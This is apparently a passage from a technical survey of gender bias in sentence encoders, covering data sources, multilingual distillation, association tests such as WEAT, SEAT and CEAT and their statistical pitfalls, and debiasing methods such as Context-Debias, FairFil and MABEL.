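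Dolci, Azzalini and Tanelli (2023), in *Improving Gender-Related Fairness in Sentence Encoders*, tested how much SNLI contributes to gender bias. They scored each sentence by how far its words leaned along a gender direction, leaving out explicitly gendered words like "mother". Sentences about beauty pageants and make-up had the highest female scores, and sentences about football and baseball had the highest male ones. They then retrained a sentence encoder on edited versions of the corpus, either removing the 3% to 10% of pairs that scored highest or adding gender-swapped copies of such pairs.

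Removing pairs from the corpus and adding swapped copies both reduced the encoder's association bias. The average effect over six gender tests was 1.25 with the original corpus, between 1.01 and 1.18 after removals, and between 1.03 and 1.21 with swapped copies. Accuracy on a range of language tasks stayed about the same. Bias fell steadily as the researchers added more swapped copies. But removing 7% of the pairs helped less than removing 3%, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

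Most of the bias remained in every version. One likely reason is that the encoder took GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl as its input, and editing SNLI did not change the associations already in those vectors. The experiment is therefore evidence that fine-tuning data causes some of the bias, but less than the pretrained vectors do, at least for this encoder, a recurrent network older than today's transformers.

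*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2025) found that references to men dominated Spanish and Valencian corpora. It used a language model to count references to people because grammatical gender makes simple word counts unreliable. Training on male-dominated data affected what generative models wrote, but a small amount of further training on data skewed towards women reduced the effect.

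### English examples for other languages

Multilingual models start from broader text. Multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R, a similar model, learned from Common Crawl text in 100. But the examples used to train models to recognize sentences with the same meaning, including SNLI and the similarity ratings used for Sentence-BERT, have often been entirely in English.

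Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned XLM-R on English data alone and compared its cosine scores with human ratings. The rank correlation (out of 100) was 78.2 for pairs of English sentences, 64.4 for pairs of Arabic sentences, and only 44.0 when one sentence was English and the other Arabic. Some of what the encoder learned about similarity carried over to Arabic, but it hadn't learned to give English and Arabic sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

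Sentence translations can help with this, but they are also unevenly distributed across languages. Reimers and Gurevych assembled about 25 million English–German pairs and 38 million English–Arabic pairs. For an experiment on languages with less data, they had 296,000 pairs for Georgian, 173,000 for Swahili, 119,000 for Tatar and 36,000 for Tagalog. More pairs don't always produce better results, however. Their model scored 76.7 on English–Arabic similarity when trained on 27,000 pairs from Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences for language learners, but 66.1 when trained on more than 8 million pairs from United Nations documents.

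MS MARCO, a large collection of English search queries and passages, is a common source of training examples for retrieval. Jang and colleagues describe its multilingual version, mMARCO, as Google translations of the English material into 14 languages. An encoder trained on the Hindi version learns from Hindi wording, but the queries came from people searching in English, so the data presumably include little on topics that matter mainly to Hindi speakers. The encoder can also learn the translation system's mistakes, including any wrong gender assigned to a person.

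Translated tests can't reveal which topics are missing from the training text. Reimers and Gurevych report that XLM-R scored 79.2 on a Korean similarity test after training on machine-translated Korean examples. The test was also translated from English, then corrected by professional translators, so it measured only how well the encoder handled English subject matter in Korean.

### Copying an English teacher

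Reimers and Gurevych proposed a more direct way to use English data. They start with a trained English encoder, the teacher M, and a multilingual model, the student M̂. For each English sentence s and its translation t, the student learns to give both of them the vector that the teacher gives s. The loss over a batch of n pairs is

L = (1/n) Σ [ ‖M(s) − M̂(s)‖² + ‖M(s) − M̂(t)‖² ]

The first term keeps the student's English vectors close to the teacher's, and the second moves the vector of each translation toward the same teacher vector. The teacher never encodes the translation. This matters because English BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 mostly English tokens. It splits words from other Latin-alphabet languages into short fragments and replaces words in other alphabets with a single "unknown" token. XLM-R is a better student because it has 250,000 tokens drawn from 100 languages.

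The main experiments used one student for 50 languages and a Sentence-BERT teacher trained on the English inference and similarity data. The score for English–Arabic pairs rose from 44.0 to 77.8, close to the 82.5 for English pairs. On the Korean test, the method scored 81.5, higher than training on translated examples. XLM-R was not pretrained on Tagalog, but with only 36,000 sentence pairs, the student found the right Tagalog translation of an English sentence 86% of the time. A language with little pretraining text can therefore still get good embeddings, although finding translations is easier than judging finer differences in meaning.

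The approach also seems to reduce the preference for particular language combinations. When Reimers and Gurevych pooled sentence pairs from ten language combinations and ranked them together, the student's correlation with human ratings fell 0.11 points below its average on the separate sets, compared with a drop of 1.29 points for LaBSE, an encoder trained on six billion translation pairs.

The drawback is that the English encoder determines which sentences count as similar in every other language. If the student matched its teacher perfectly, the cosine between two Turkish sentences would equal the cosine between their English translations. If the teacher placed "the engineer is here" closer to "he is here" than to "she is here", the student would reproduce that association in all 50 languages, regardless of how the Turkish or Korean text described engineers. The teacher was trained on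 SNLI, so stereotypes in that dataset's English sentence pairs could have reached the other languages.

This inheritance follows from the loss, but its size in real models has to be measured. Reimers and Gurevych showed that the teacher's similarity scores transfer well, but did not test whether its gender associations do. The student matches the teacher only approximately, and its own pretraining in each language may leave it with other associations. Translation can also change the information about gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the loss trains the student to match one Turkish sentence to two different English vectors. The loss is lowest at a point between them, nearer to the vector for whichever pronoun is more common in the English half of the data.

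Later work has reused the method with newer teachers. *Sentence Embedding Models for Ancient Greek Using Multilingual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) tried two English encoders, one of them trained on more than a billion text pairs, as teachers for an Ancient Greek model. Any associations the student model takes from its teacher would come from modern English, not ancient texts. A historian who measured gender stereotypes in the student's vectors could mistake the teacher's associations for those of Greek authors.

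## Measuring stereotyped association with cosine similarity

Most tests of association bias compare average cosine similarities, for example between occupations and words for men or women. They derive from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Psychologists treat faster pairing of male names with career words as a sign that a person associates men with careers. Caliskan and colleagues replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between GloVe word vectors. According to *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, this method reproduced every psychological result they tried, including several gender stereotypes.

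### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses four sets of words. X and Y are the targets, for example science words and arts words, and have the same size. A and B are the attributes, for example male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

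s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

A positive score means that w lies closer to A. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one sum from the other:

S = Σ s(x) − Σ s(y)

The effect size d divides the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / SD of s over X and Y together

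A permutation test estimates how likely the result is to arise by chance. It divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way, or in many random ways, and calculates S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as the observed S.

Three of the ten original tests concern gender, and each uses sets of eight words. The first compares male and female names by their closeness to career and family words. The second compares maths words with arts words by their closeness to male and female terms, and the third does the same with science and arts words.

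### An example with six vectors

Suppose A contains only "man", with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and B contains only "woman", with the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder gives "engineer" the vector (0.3, 0.8, 0.52). All the vectors in the example have length 1, apart from rounding, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. The cosine of "engineer" and "man" is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0 = 0.82.

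| Word | Vector | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| programmer | (0.2, 0.8, 0.57) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| nurse | (−0.3, 0.8, −0.52) | 0.46 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| receptionist | (−0.2, 0.8, −0.57) | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.24 |

With "engineer" and "programmer" in X and the other two words in Y, S is 0.60 − (−0.60) = 1.20. The average scores are 0.30 and −0.30, which differ by 0.60. The population formula, which divides the sum of squares by four, gives a standard deviation of 0.306, so d is about 1.96. Caliskan and colleagues divide by one less than the number of words, which gives a standard deviation of 0.353 and a d of 1.70. With sixteen target words, the two values of d differ by only about 3%.

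There are only six ways to divide four words equally between X and Y, and they give S values of 1.20, 0.24, 0, 0, −0.24 and −1.20. Only the real division reaches 1.20, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. With two words on each side, p cannot be lower than this, whatever the vectors are. With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 divisions, and p can be as low as 0.00008.

The method of calculating p also matters. Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the values of S and read p from its tail. This method would give a p of about 0.045 for the four occupations, which many researchers would call significant. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that their data did not always fit a normal curve, so they counted the divisions directly.

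A small difference in similarity can produce a high d. If "man" and "woman" were (0.06, 0.998, 0) and (−0.06, 0.998, 0), all four scores would be a tenth as large, but d would still be 1.96. The maximum of 2 occurs when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share a lower one, however close the two scores are. The test can therefore make a slight but consistent bias look severe. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

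The effect size is also purely relative. Adding 0.5 to every association score would leave d unchanged, although all four occupations would lie closer to "man". A large d shows that engineers lean more male than nurses, but the separate scores are needed to see whether nurses lean female.

### From words to sentences

May and colleagues extended WEAT from words to sentences with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into several short templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here.", then applied the WEAT formulas to the sentence embeddings. They designed the templates to add as little meaning as possible, so that any association would come from the inserted word.

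They tested seven encoders from 2018 or earlier: averaged GloVe vectors, InferSent and GenSen (two recurrent networks), Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, ELMo, GPT and BERT. The table gives the effect sizes for the career test and a control test, which checks whether flowers are closer to pleasant words than insects are. A dagger marks results significant at the 1% level before correction for the number of tests.

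| Encoder | Flowers and insects, words | Flowers and insects, sentences | Names and careers, words | Names and careers, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.50† | 1.56† | 1.81† | 1.74† |
| InferSent | 1.56† | 1.65† | 1.78† | 1.69† |
| GenSen | 1.24† | 1.22† | 1.84† | 1.63† |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38† | 1.38† | 0.02 | 0.83† |
| ELMo | −0.03 | 0.42† | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.20 | 0.81† | 0.22 | 0.35 |
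| BERT | 0.22 | 0.62† | 0.21 | 0.08 |

SEAT found little sign of the career stereotype in the three newest models, ELMo, GPT and BERT. This is only weak evidence that they lack it, because the word version of the control test also found no significant association between flowers and pleasantness in these models. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model has none. They also advise against using the number of significant results, or the average effect size, as an overall measure of bias.

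One possible explanation is that cosine similarity works badly for these models. May and colleagues used BERT's CLS vector, and Reimers and Gurevych found that cosine similarities between CLS vectors match human similarity ratings much less closely than those between averaged GloVe vectors. If cosine similarity is a poor measure of meaning in general, it may also miss stereotypes that the model has learned. Contrastive training makes it a better measure, so a null result for a modern encoder would be somewhat stronger evidence that the model hasn't learned the stereotype.

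Some of the results were also inconsistent. The maths and science tests use sets of the same size and concern nearly the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. In the sentence versions, BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, while GPT's were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. ELMo's results on three tests of racial bias became more significant as the sets got smaller, the opposite of what one would expect. May and colleagues concluded that the encoders may not represent each set of sentences as a coherent concept, and that a bias found with one set might not appear with other words for the same concept.

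The sentence versions tended to give more significant results than the word versions but smaller effects. The greater significance could partly come from repeating the same names in several sentences. Eight names in the eight templates that May and colleagues list make 64 sentences, which the permutation test treats as separate items. But "This is Adam." and "That is Adam." are nearly the same text, so the p-value can be very small even when the difference depends on a few names. Keeping all of a name's sentences together when shuffling would avoid this.

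### Dependence on templates

May and colleagues also tested whether encoders associate men more than women with competence, using three kinds of text. For BERT, the effect was −0.81 with single words, 0.39 with the neutral templates, and 1.17 with sentences such as "Amy is an engineer." and "The engineer is competent." Only the last was significant at the 1% level, and it was no longer significant after the correction for multiple tests. The names and adjectives were the same in all three, so the sign of the effect depended on the wording around them.

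Other studies have reported similar findings. Orgad and Belinkov cite work by Delobelle and colleagues, who applied one measure to templates from several studies and found little correlation between the results. Orgad and Belinkov also cite evidence that the choice of word lists can change a study's conclusions. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) reports that SEAT behaved erratically with BERT when the templates contained more context.

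Tan and Celis used the vector of the inserted word instead of the embedding of the whole sentence. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) explains that this is meant to keep the rest of the sentence from distorting the result. Tan and Celis ran 92 tests, 34 of them on gender. Their results still varied between two sizes of BERT. On tests that combined race and gender, 71% of the effects were positive and significant for the smaller version and 38% for the larger one.

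Tests on word vectors are useful for locating a bias inside a model, but they are only indirect evidence about its sentence embeddings. A search engine compares pooled embeddings of whole texts, and pooling can weaken or strengthen an association found in a single word's vector.

### Sampling natural contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with sentences people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) finds sentences containing each test word in 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. It encodes the sentences, picks one vector at random for each word and calculates d. It repeats this 10,000 times with different sentences. With only two sentences per word and five words in each of the four sets, there would be 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations.

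The test combines the 10,000 effect sizes dᵢ in a weighted average:

Combined effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the estimated error variance of one effect size, and σ² is the variance between samples. This is a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ.

Guo and Caliskan found that the measured size of the same bias varied greatly with context in ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2. In some cases the combined effect was the opposite of the stereotype. They describe Tan and Celis's results as individual draws from the distributions of effect sizes across contexts, which helps explain why studies with different templates disagree. Overall, ELMo had the largest effects, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2.

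The spread of the effects is more informative than the p-value of their average. The combined effects in CEAT were significant in every test, but the statistical model treats the samples as 10,000 separate studies, even though they all reuse the same few dozen words. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise for those words, and with enough samples even a negligible average effect would become significant. More samples would not show whether the effect holds for other names or occupations.

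CEAT also uses single-word vectors. One could apply the same idea to pooled embeddings, but two natural sentences about an engineer and a nurse usually differ in much more than the occupation, so the comparison would need many sentences per word or pairs of natural sentences that differ only in the word being tested.

### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

Template tests rely on an embedding responding to the gender stated in a sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?* with a Dutch BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 books. They used a linear classifier to find a direction separating male words from female words, then measured how far the vectors of occupation words extended along it in 5,148 sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They counted a result as correct if the occupation's vector fell on the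 side that matched the gender of the sentence's subject.

The vector was on the correct side in 82.5% of the sentences that matched a stereotype, but in only 43.7% of those that contradicted one. Dutch has female forms of some occupational nouns, such as "directrice" for a female director. For women in mostly male occupations, 83% of the vectors were on the female side when the sentence used a female form, but only 9% were when it used the ordinary form, which speakers use for both men and women.

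Klein and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to use explicit gender cues, but their measure records only which side of zero a vector falls on. If changing "he" to "she" moved "plumber" from 3 to 1 on the male side, the pronoun would have affected the vector, but the result would still count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on ELMo's occupation vectors and found clear traces of the stated gender. The Dutch results are therefore better evidence of a strong male default than of a model unaffected by pronouns.

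They also come from a small model and from the vectors of single words. In a mean-pooled sentence embedding, the vector for "she" would contribute directly to the average, even if the vector for "plumber" hardly changed. A SEAT score can't separate these two contributions. An encoder could place "She is a plumber." close to other sentences about women because of the pronoun, while the part that comes from "plumber" is still associated with men.

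### The effect of anisotropy

Anisotropy can also distort these tests, since a few directions in which all the vectors vary strongly can dominate the cosines. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by whitening the vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector μ and rescales the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

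Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Ono and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 words or sentences per model. They then ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening.

Whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of the 70 combinations, with twelve associations losing significance and ten gaining it. For GPT-2, the most anisotropic of the seven models, the effect went from −0.58 to 0.69 in the maths test and from −0.54 to 0.81 in the science test. The values before whitening suggested a weak association opposite to the stereotype, though none of the four values was significant. This casts doubt on rankings that put GPT-2 among the least biased models, including CEAT's, which also uses unwhitened vectors.

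Whitening clearly improved GPT-2's cosines in general. Their correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one dataset, which makes the whitened bias scores more believable. The whitened scores are less convincing for the study's two contrastively trained encoders, SimCSE models based on BERT and RoBERTa, because whitening slightly worsened the match between their cosines and human ratings of sentence similarity. The match fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for the BERT version and from 0.85 to 0.81 for the RoBERTa version. In the BERT version, whitening raised the maths effect from 0.47 to 1.18 and the science effect from 0.59 to 0.98, making both stereotypes significant. In the RoBERTa version, it lowered the career effect from 1.61 to 0.99.

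It is unclear which score is more accurate for encoders like these. Ono and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences and did not test sentence embeddings for bias. Their results are mainly a reason to calculate the score both ways and to distrust it if the two versions disagree.

### An audit of LaBSE and E5

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, applied cosine measures to six newer sentence encoders: two multilingual encoders, LaBSE and the base version of E5, and four fine-tuned versions of E5. Two of the four were fine-tuned by binary classification to separate relevant from irrelevant documents, and the other two by distillation from a teacher model. Yadav works for the recruitment company Randstad but did not test its data or production models.

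The audit uses two datasets instead of SEAT's artificial sentences. Yadav took 99,000 biographies in 28 occupations from Bias in Bios and calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each occupation. Yadav treats a higher average as a sign of less bias, because it means the encoder represents men and women in the same job more similarly.

The other dataset, StereoSet, contains sentences with a gap and three possible completions: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. An item of this kind might complete "The engineer was very ..." with "awkward", "sociable" or "triangular". StereoSet's creators designed it for language models, which assign probabilities to the completions. Yadav instead encoded the incomplete sentence and each completion, and calculated

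bias score = mean cos(context, stereotype) − mean cos(context, anti-stereotype)

A positive score means the encoder places stereotypical completions closer to their contexts. The 2,106 items cover occupation (810), race (962), gender (255) and religion (79).

#### Treating pairs as independent

Yadav's initial analysis compared two models by pooling the cosines of all male–female pairs, up to about 290 million for one occupation. A standard significance test gave a p-value of almost zero for a difference of 0.0046 in the average cosine.

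The test was invalid because the pairs were not independent. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, there are a million pairs but only 2,000 biographies. One woman's unusual biography would affect 1,000 of the cosines, and the test would treat those cosines as independent observations. As a rough guide, a standard error based on a million observations is about 32 times smaller than one based on 1,000.

Yadav corrected this by treating each occupation as one observation. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired values, compared each fine-tuned model with E5-base across the 28 occupations. For the uncertainty within an occupation, Yadav repeatedly resampled the biographies themselves. This is quick because the average cosine between two groups of unit vectors equals the dot product of the groups' average vectors:

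mean cos(m, f) = m̄ · f̄

A permutation test for StereoSet shuffled the labels "stereotype" and "anti-stereotype" 5,000 times within each category. In the table, a dagger marks StereoSet scores with p below 0.05.

| Model | Average male–female cosine | Change from E5-base | p-value of change | StereoSet, occupation | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | – | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |
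| E5-base | 0.776 | – | – | 0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| E5-base, classification | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.22 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 |
| E5-large, classification | 0.719 | −0.057 | 0.00006 | −0.0015 | 0.0064 |
| E5-base, distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 | 0.000000007 | 0.0129† | 0.0132† |
| E5-large, distillation | 0.585 | −0.191 | 0.000000007 | 0.0066† | 0.0025 |

The average cosine fell in all 28 occupations after distillation, while classification training made no significant difference to E5-base. Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias. The figures for E5-large are harder to interpret, because the audit compared them with the smaller E5-base and did not test the original E5-large.

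#### Did distillation increase gender bias?

The corrected test shows that the fall in the average cosine was not due to chance, but the fall may have nothing to do with gender. If men's and women's biographies had the same average vector, the measure would equal the squared length of that vector, which shrinks as the biographies spread out. An encoder that spread all biographies further apart would therefore seem more biased even if it treated men and women identically.

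A better measure would also use the average cosines within each gender:

‖m̄ − f̄‖² = ‖m̄‖² + ‖f̄‖² − 2 m̄ · f̄

Suppose one encoder has an average cosine of 0.780 within each gender and 0.776 between genders, while another has averages of 0.600 and 0.599. The second looks far more biased on Yadav's measure, but the squared distance between its male and female averages is 0.002, compared with 0.008 for the first. Even this distance mainly reflects gender information, because an encoder that represents pronouns accurately will separate the two groups somewhat.

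Yadav checked the result by subtracting the average vector from every embedding and, separately, by removing the directions of greatest variance. The difference between the distilled models and E5-base was unstable under these changes and sometimes reversed, so Yadav does not treat the fall in the raw cosine as conclusive on its own.

The six-vector example shows why centring can have such an effect. The average of the six vectors is (0, 0.8, 0), and subtracting it changes the cosine between "engineer" and "nurse" from 0.28 to −1. But d remains 1.96, because "man" and "woman" share the component being subtracted. An association score is a difference between two cosines, so it is less sensitive to a shared component than a raw average. It can still change when whitening rescales the directions, as it did in Ono and colleagues' tests.

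The training method suggests another reason for doubt. The distilled E5-base was trained to imitate the original E5-base, so imitation alone would not explain why it became more biased. MarginMSE, which Yadav gives as an example of a distillation loss, trains the student to match the teacher's difference in score between a relevant and an irrelevant document. Lowering all the student's cosines by 0.2 would not change these differences, so this loss would not prevent a general fall in cosines.

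The case for a real increase in bias therefore depends on StereoSet. Both distilled models favoured stereotypical completions about occupations. For E5-base the score rose from 0.0018 to 0.0129, probably too much to be explained by a wider spread of the vectors. But Yadav ran 24 tests without correcting for multiple testing, so about one false positive would be likely even if no model had a preference. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.002, which the occupation score meets for the distilled E5-base (p = 0.0004) but not for the distilled E5-large (p = 0.016).

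The evidence on gender is weaker still. The distilled E5-base has a significant score of 0.0132, while the version trained by classification has a slightly higher score of 0.0142 that is not significant. The tests compare each score with zero, not with the score from the other training method. On race, the score of E5-base fell from 0.0094 to −0.0004 after distillation. The audit provides some evidence that distillation strengthened stereotypes about occupations in one model, and little evidence that it increased gender bias.

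### Which comparisons the scores support

Cosine scores are best suited to comparing groups of words within one encoder, for example to test whether occupations like "engineer" have a stronger male association than occupations like "nurse". The result is more convincing if it holds for several templates and for words outside the original lists. The p-value should come from resampling people, names or occupations, since adding templates or pairs does not add independent evidence. A study should report the raw difference in cosine alongside the effect size d, because the raw difference determines whether the association could change a ranking.

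Comparing an encoder before and after fine-tuning is reasonable if the texts stay the same and the result still holds after centring the embeddings. Researchers also need to test whether the change in score is significant, since one significant score and one non-significant score do not establish a difference. If they use average cosines between groups, they need the averages within each group too.

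Comparing different encoders is much less reliable. LaBSE's StereoSet scores for occupation and gender are close to zero, even though it has by far the lowest male–female cosine in Yadav's audit, which would suggest the most bias. Yadav attributes much of the difference in cosines between model families to anisotropy and does not use that difference to rank them. Effect sizes remove differences of scale but still depend on each model's geometry and on how it handles the templates. At most, they can show that an association runs in the same direction in several encoders.

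None of these studies tested encoders adapted from large language models, such as Qwen3 Embedding or Gemini Embedding 2, so scores for those models still need the same checks. Yadav did not measure rankings either, so an employer who wants to know whether a search ranks women below equally qualified men has to run the search and compare their positions.

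## Methods for reducing gender bias in sentence embeddings

Developers can try to reduce gender bias by changing the text an encoder learns from, its training loss, or the vectors it returns after training. Researchers developed most of these methods for BERT and related models, and usually evaluated them by averaging the absolute effect sizes of several SEAT gender tests. A lower average means less measured association. They also report accuracy on language tasks, often from the GLUE collection, to check how much useful information the model lost through debiasing.

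### Swapping gendered words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training text, using a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt". The right swap can depend on grammar, since "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". Some copies also make little sense, such as one about a man giving birth.

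Pretraining BERT from scratch on the enlarged text takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually continue training an existing model. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) does this with BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Its bias score compares the probabilities a model gives to male and female words when it fills a gap in a sentence about an occupation. For BERT-base, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". This test closely resembles the training task, since the model had just been trained to fill gaps in text where male and female pronouns were equally common, and it doesn't show whether the sentence embeddings changed.

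Augmentation has done worse on SEAT. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) includes results from an earlier comparison by Meade and colleagues, in which BERT's average effect size rose from 0.620 to 0.722 after augmentation. One possible reason is that the word-prediction loss doesn't compare whole sentences, so it doesn't directly correct the similarities that SEAT measures.

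### Editing sentence pairs

The pairs used for fine-tuning are a smaller and more direct target. Dolci and colleagues removed stereotyped SNLI pairs or added gender-swapped copies of them. Their program swapped 122 gendered words and replaced first names with equally popular names of the other gender. It changed both sentences in a pair, so the label stayed valid. If "A girl in pink twirls a ribbon" implies "A ribbon is being twirled", so does the version with a boy. But about 40% of the pairs they selected contained no word to swap, and a word list can't balance a sentence like "Football players scoring touchdowns".

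Dolci and colleagues compared their edited corpora with hard-debiasing, an older method that removes a gender direction from the vectors of all words except explicitly gendered ones. They applied it to the GloVe vectors that their encoder takes as input and retrained the encoder on the original SNLI. The average SEAT effect fell from 1.25 to 0.68, lower than with any edited corpus. The average score on language tasks also fell, from 79.5 to 77.7, whereas editing the corpora had barely changed it.

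With word2vec vectors as input, hard-debiasing reduced the SEAT average from 1.35 to 0.93 and lowered task performance by only half a point. It also weakened the harmless association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, from 1.57 to 0.68. Part of the improvement on the gender tests may therefore come from a general weakening of associations.

### Making occupations perpendicular to gender

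Context-Debias, which Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, introduced, fine-tunes an encoder with a special loss. It needs one list of gendered words and another of stereotyped words, such as occupations, along with sentences that contain them. For each gendered word a, the method averages the word's vectors over all its sentences to get v(a). Training then minimises

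L = α Σ (v(a) · E(t, x))² + β Σ ‖E(w, x) − E₀(w, x)‖²

Here E(t, x) is the vector of the stereotyped word t in sentence x, and E₀ is the encoder before fine-tuning. The first sum covers every combination of a gendered word, a stereotyped word and a sentence containing that stereotyped word. The second covers all the words in sentences that contain a gendered word. The weights α and β are 0.2 and 0.8.

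The first term of the loss rewards the encoder for making the embedding of "nurse" perpendicular to those of "she" and "he". The second rewards it for keeping the embeddings of sentences about men and women as they were, so that it still represents gender where the text states it. The first term is stricter than neutrality, which would only require "nurse" to be equally close to both pronouns. It also penalises the similarity between "nurse" and "she" that comes from both referring to a person.

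Kaneko and Bollegala applied the loss to every layer of five models. As a control, they combined the lists of stereotyped and gendered words, picked both sets at random from the combined list, and repeated the procedure. The SEAT columns below show the average absolute effect across their three gender tests.

| Model | SEAT, original | SEAT, Context-Debias | SEAT, random words | Tasks, original | Tasks, Context-Debias | Tasks, random words |
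|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

The method greatly reduced the SEAT scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT, but both models also lost about 12 points on the tasks. They lost slightly more when random words were used in place of the proper lists, so the drop seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the removal of gender associations. In BERT, random words lowered the SEAT average almost as much as the proper lists did. Kaneko and Bollegala chose their settings using data from the career test, one of the three, so its scores are less independent.

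### Training on gender-swapped sentences

Several methods train an encoder, or a small network attached to it, by comparing sentences with their gender-swapped versions. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (Kenneweg, Schröder et al., 2024) uses the simplest loss, the distance ‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ between the embeddings of a sentence s and its swapped version s′. This loss is lowest when "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor" get the same vector, so the method deliberately removes gender information. An encoder could also lower the loss by shrinking all its vectors, so the researchers alternated training on this loss with training on word prediction.

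One study trained BERT with a debiasing loss, using 11 word pairs and 20,000 news sentences. It then froze BERT and trained a probe to predict, from neutral sentences about occupations, how stereotypically male or female people consider each occupation. The error of a nonlinear probe rose from 0.0018 to 0.0159, close to the 0.0197 from always guessing the average. Accuracy on three language tasks fell by 1.0 to 1.9 points when the study also used the loss during fine-tuning. The higher error is promising but may overstate the effect, because the probe had at most 50 passes through the data and would learn more slowly if training shrank the vectors somewhat.

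#### FairFil

*FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) leaves the encoder unchanged and passes its embeddings through a one-layer network, the filter. A contrastive loss pulls together the filtered embeddings of a sentence and its gender-swapped version, and pushes other sentences away so that the filter doesn't give every text the same vector. A second term reduces the information about the gendered word in the filtered embedding. With the contrastive loss alone, BERT's average SEAT effect fell from 0.354 to 0.179, and adding the second term lowered it to 0.150.

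Cheng and colleagues assume that all the bias in a sentence comes from its gendered words. But "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" share the word "nurse". The loss rewards the filter for keeping what the sentences share, which can include any female association of "nurse" itself.

#### MABEL

He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, instead adjust the similarity between different sentences. They took pairs from SNLI and a similar corpus in which a premise p implies a hypothesis h and at least one of the two contains a gendered word. They then added a swapped copy (p̂, ĥ) of each pair. The training combines a contrastive loss, word prediction and an alignment loss:

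L = (1/m) Σ [cos(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ) − cos(pᵢ, hᵢ)]²

where m is the number of original pairs in the batch. This loss rewards the encoder for giving a pair and its swapped copy the same cosine. Suppose the premise is "A man in scrubs is checking a patient's pulse" and the hypothesis is "A nurse is at work". The hypothesis has no gendered word, so it is the same in the copy. If its cosine is 0.6 with the premise about a man and 0.7 with the one about a woman, the pair adds 0.01 to the sum. Training reduces this by making the sentence about the nurse equally close to both, which is almost exactly what the absence of association bias means.

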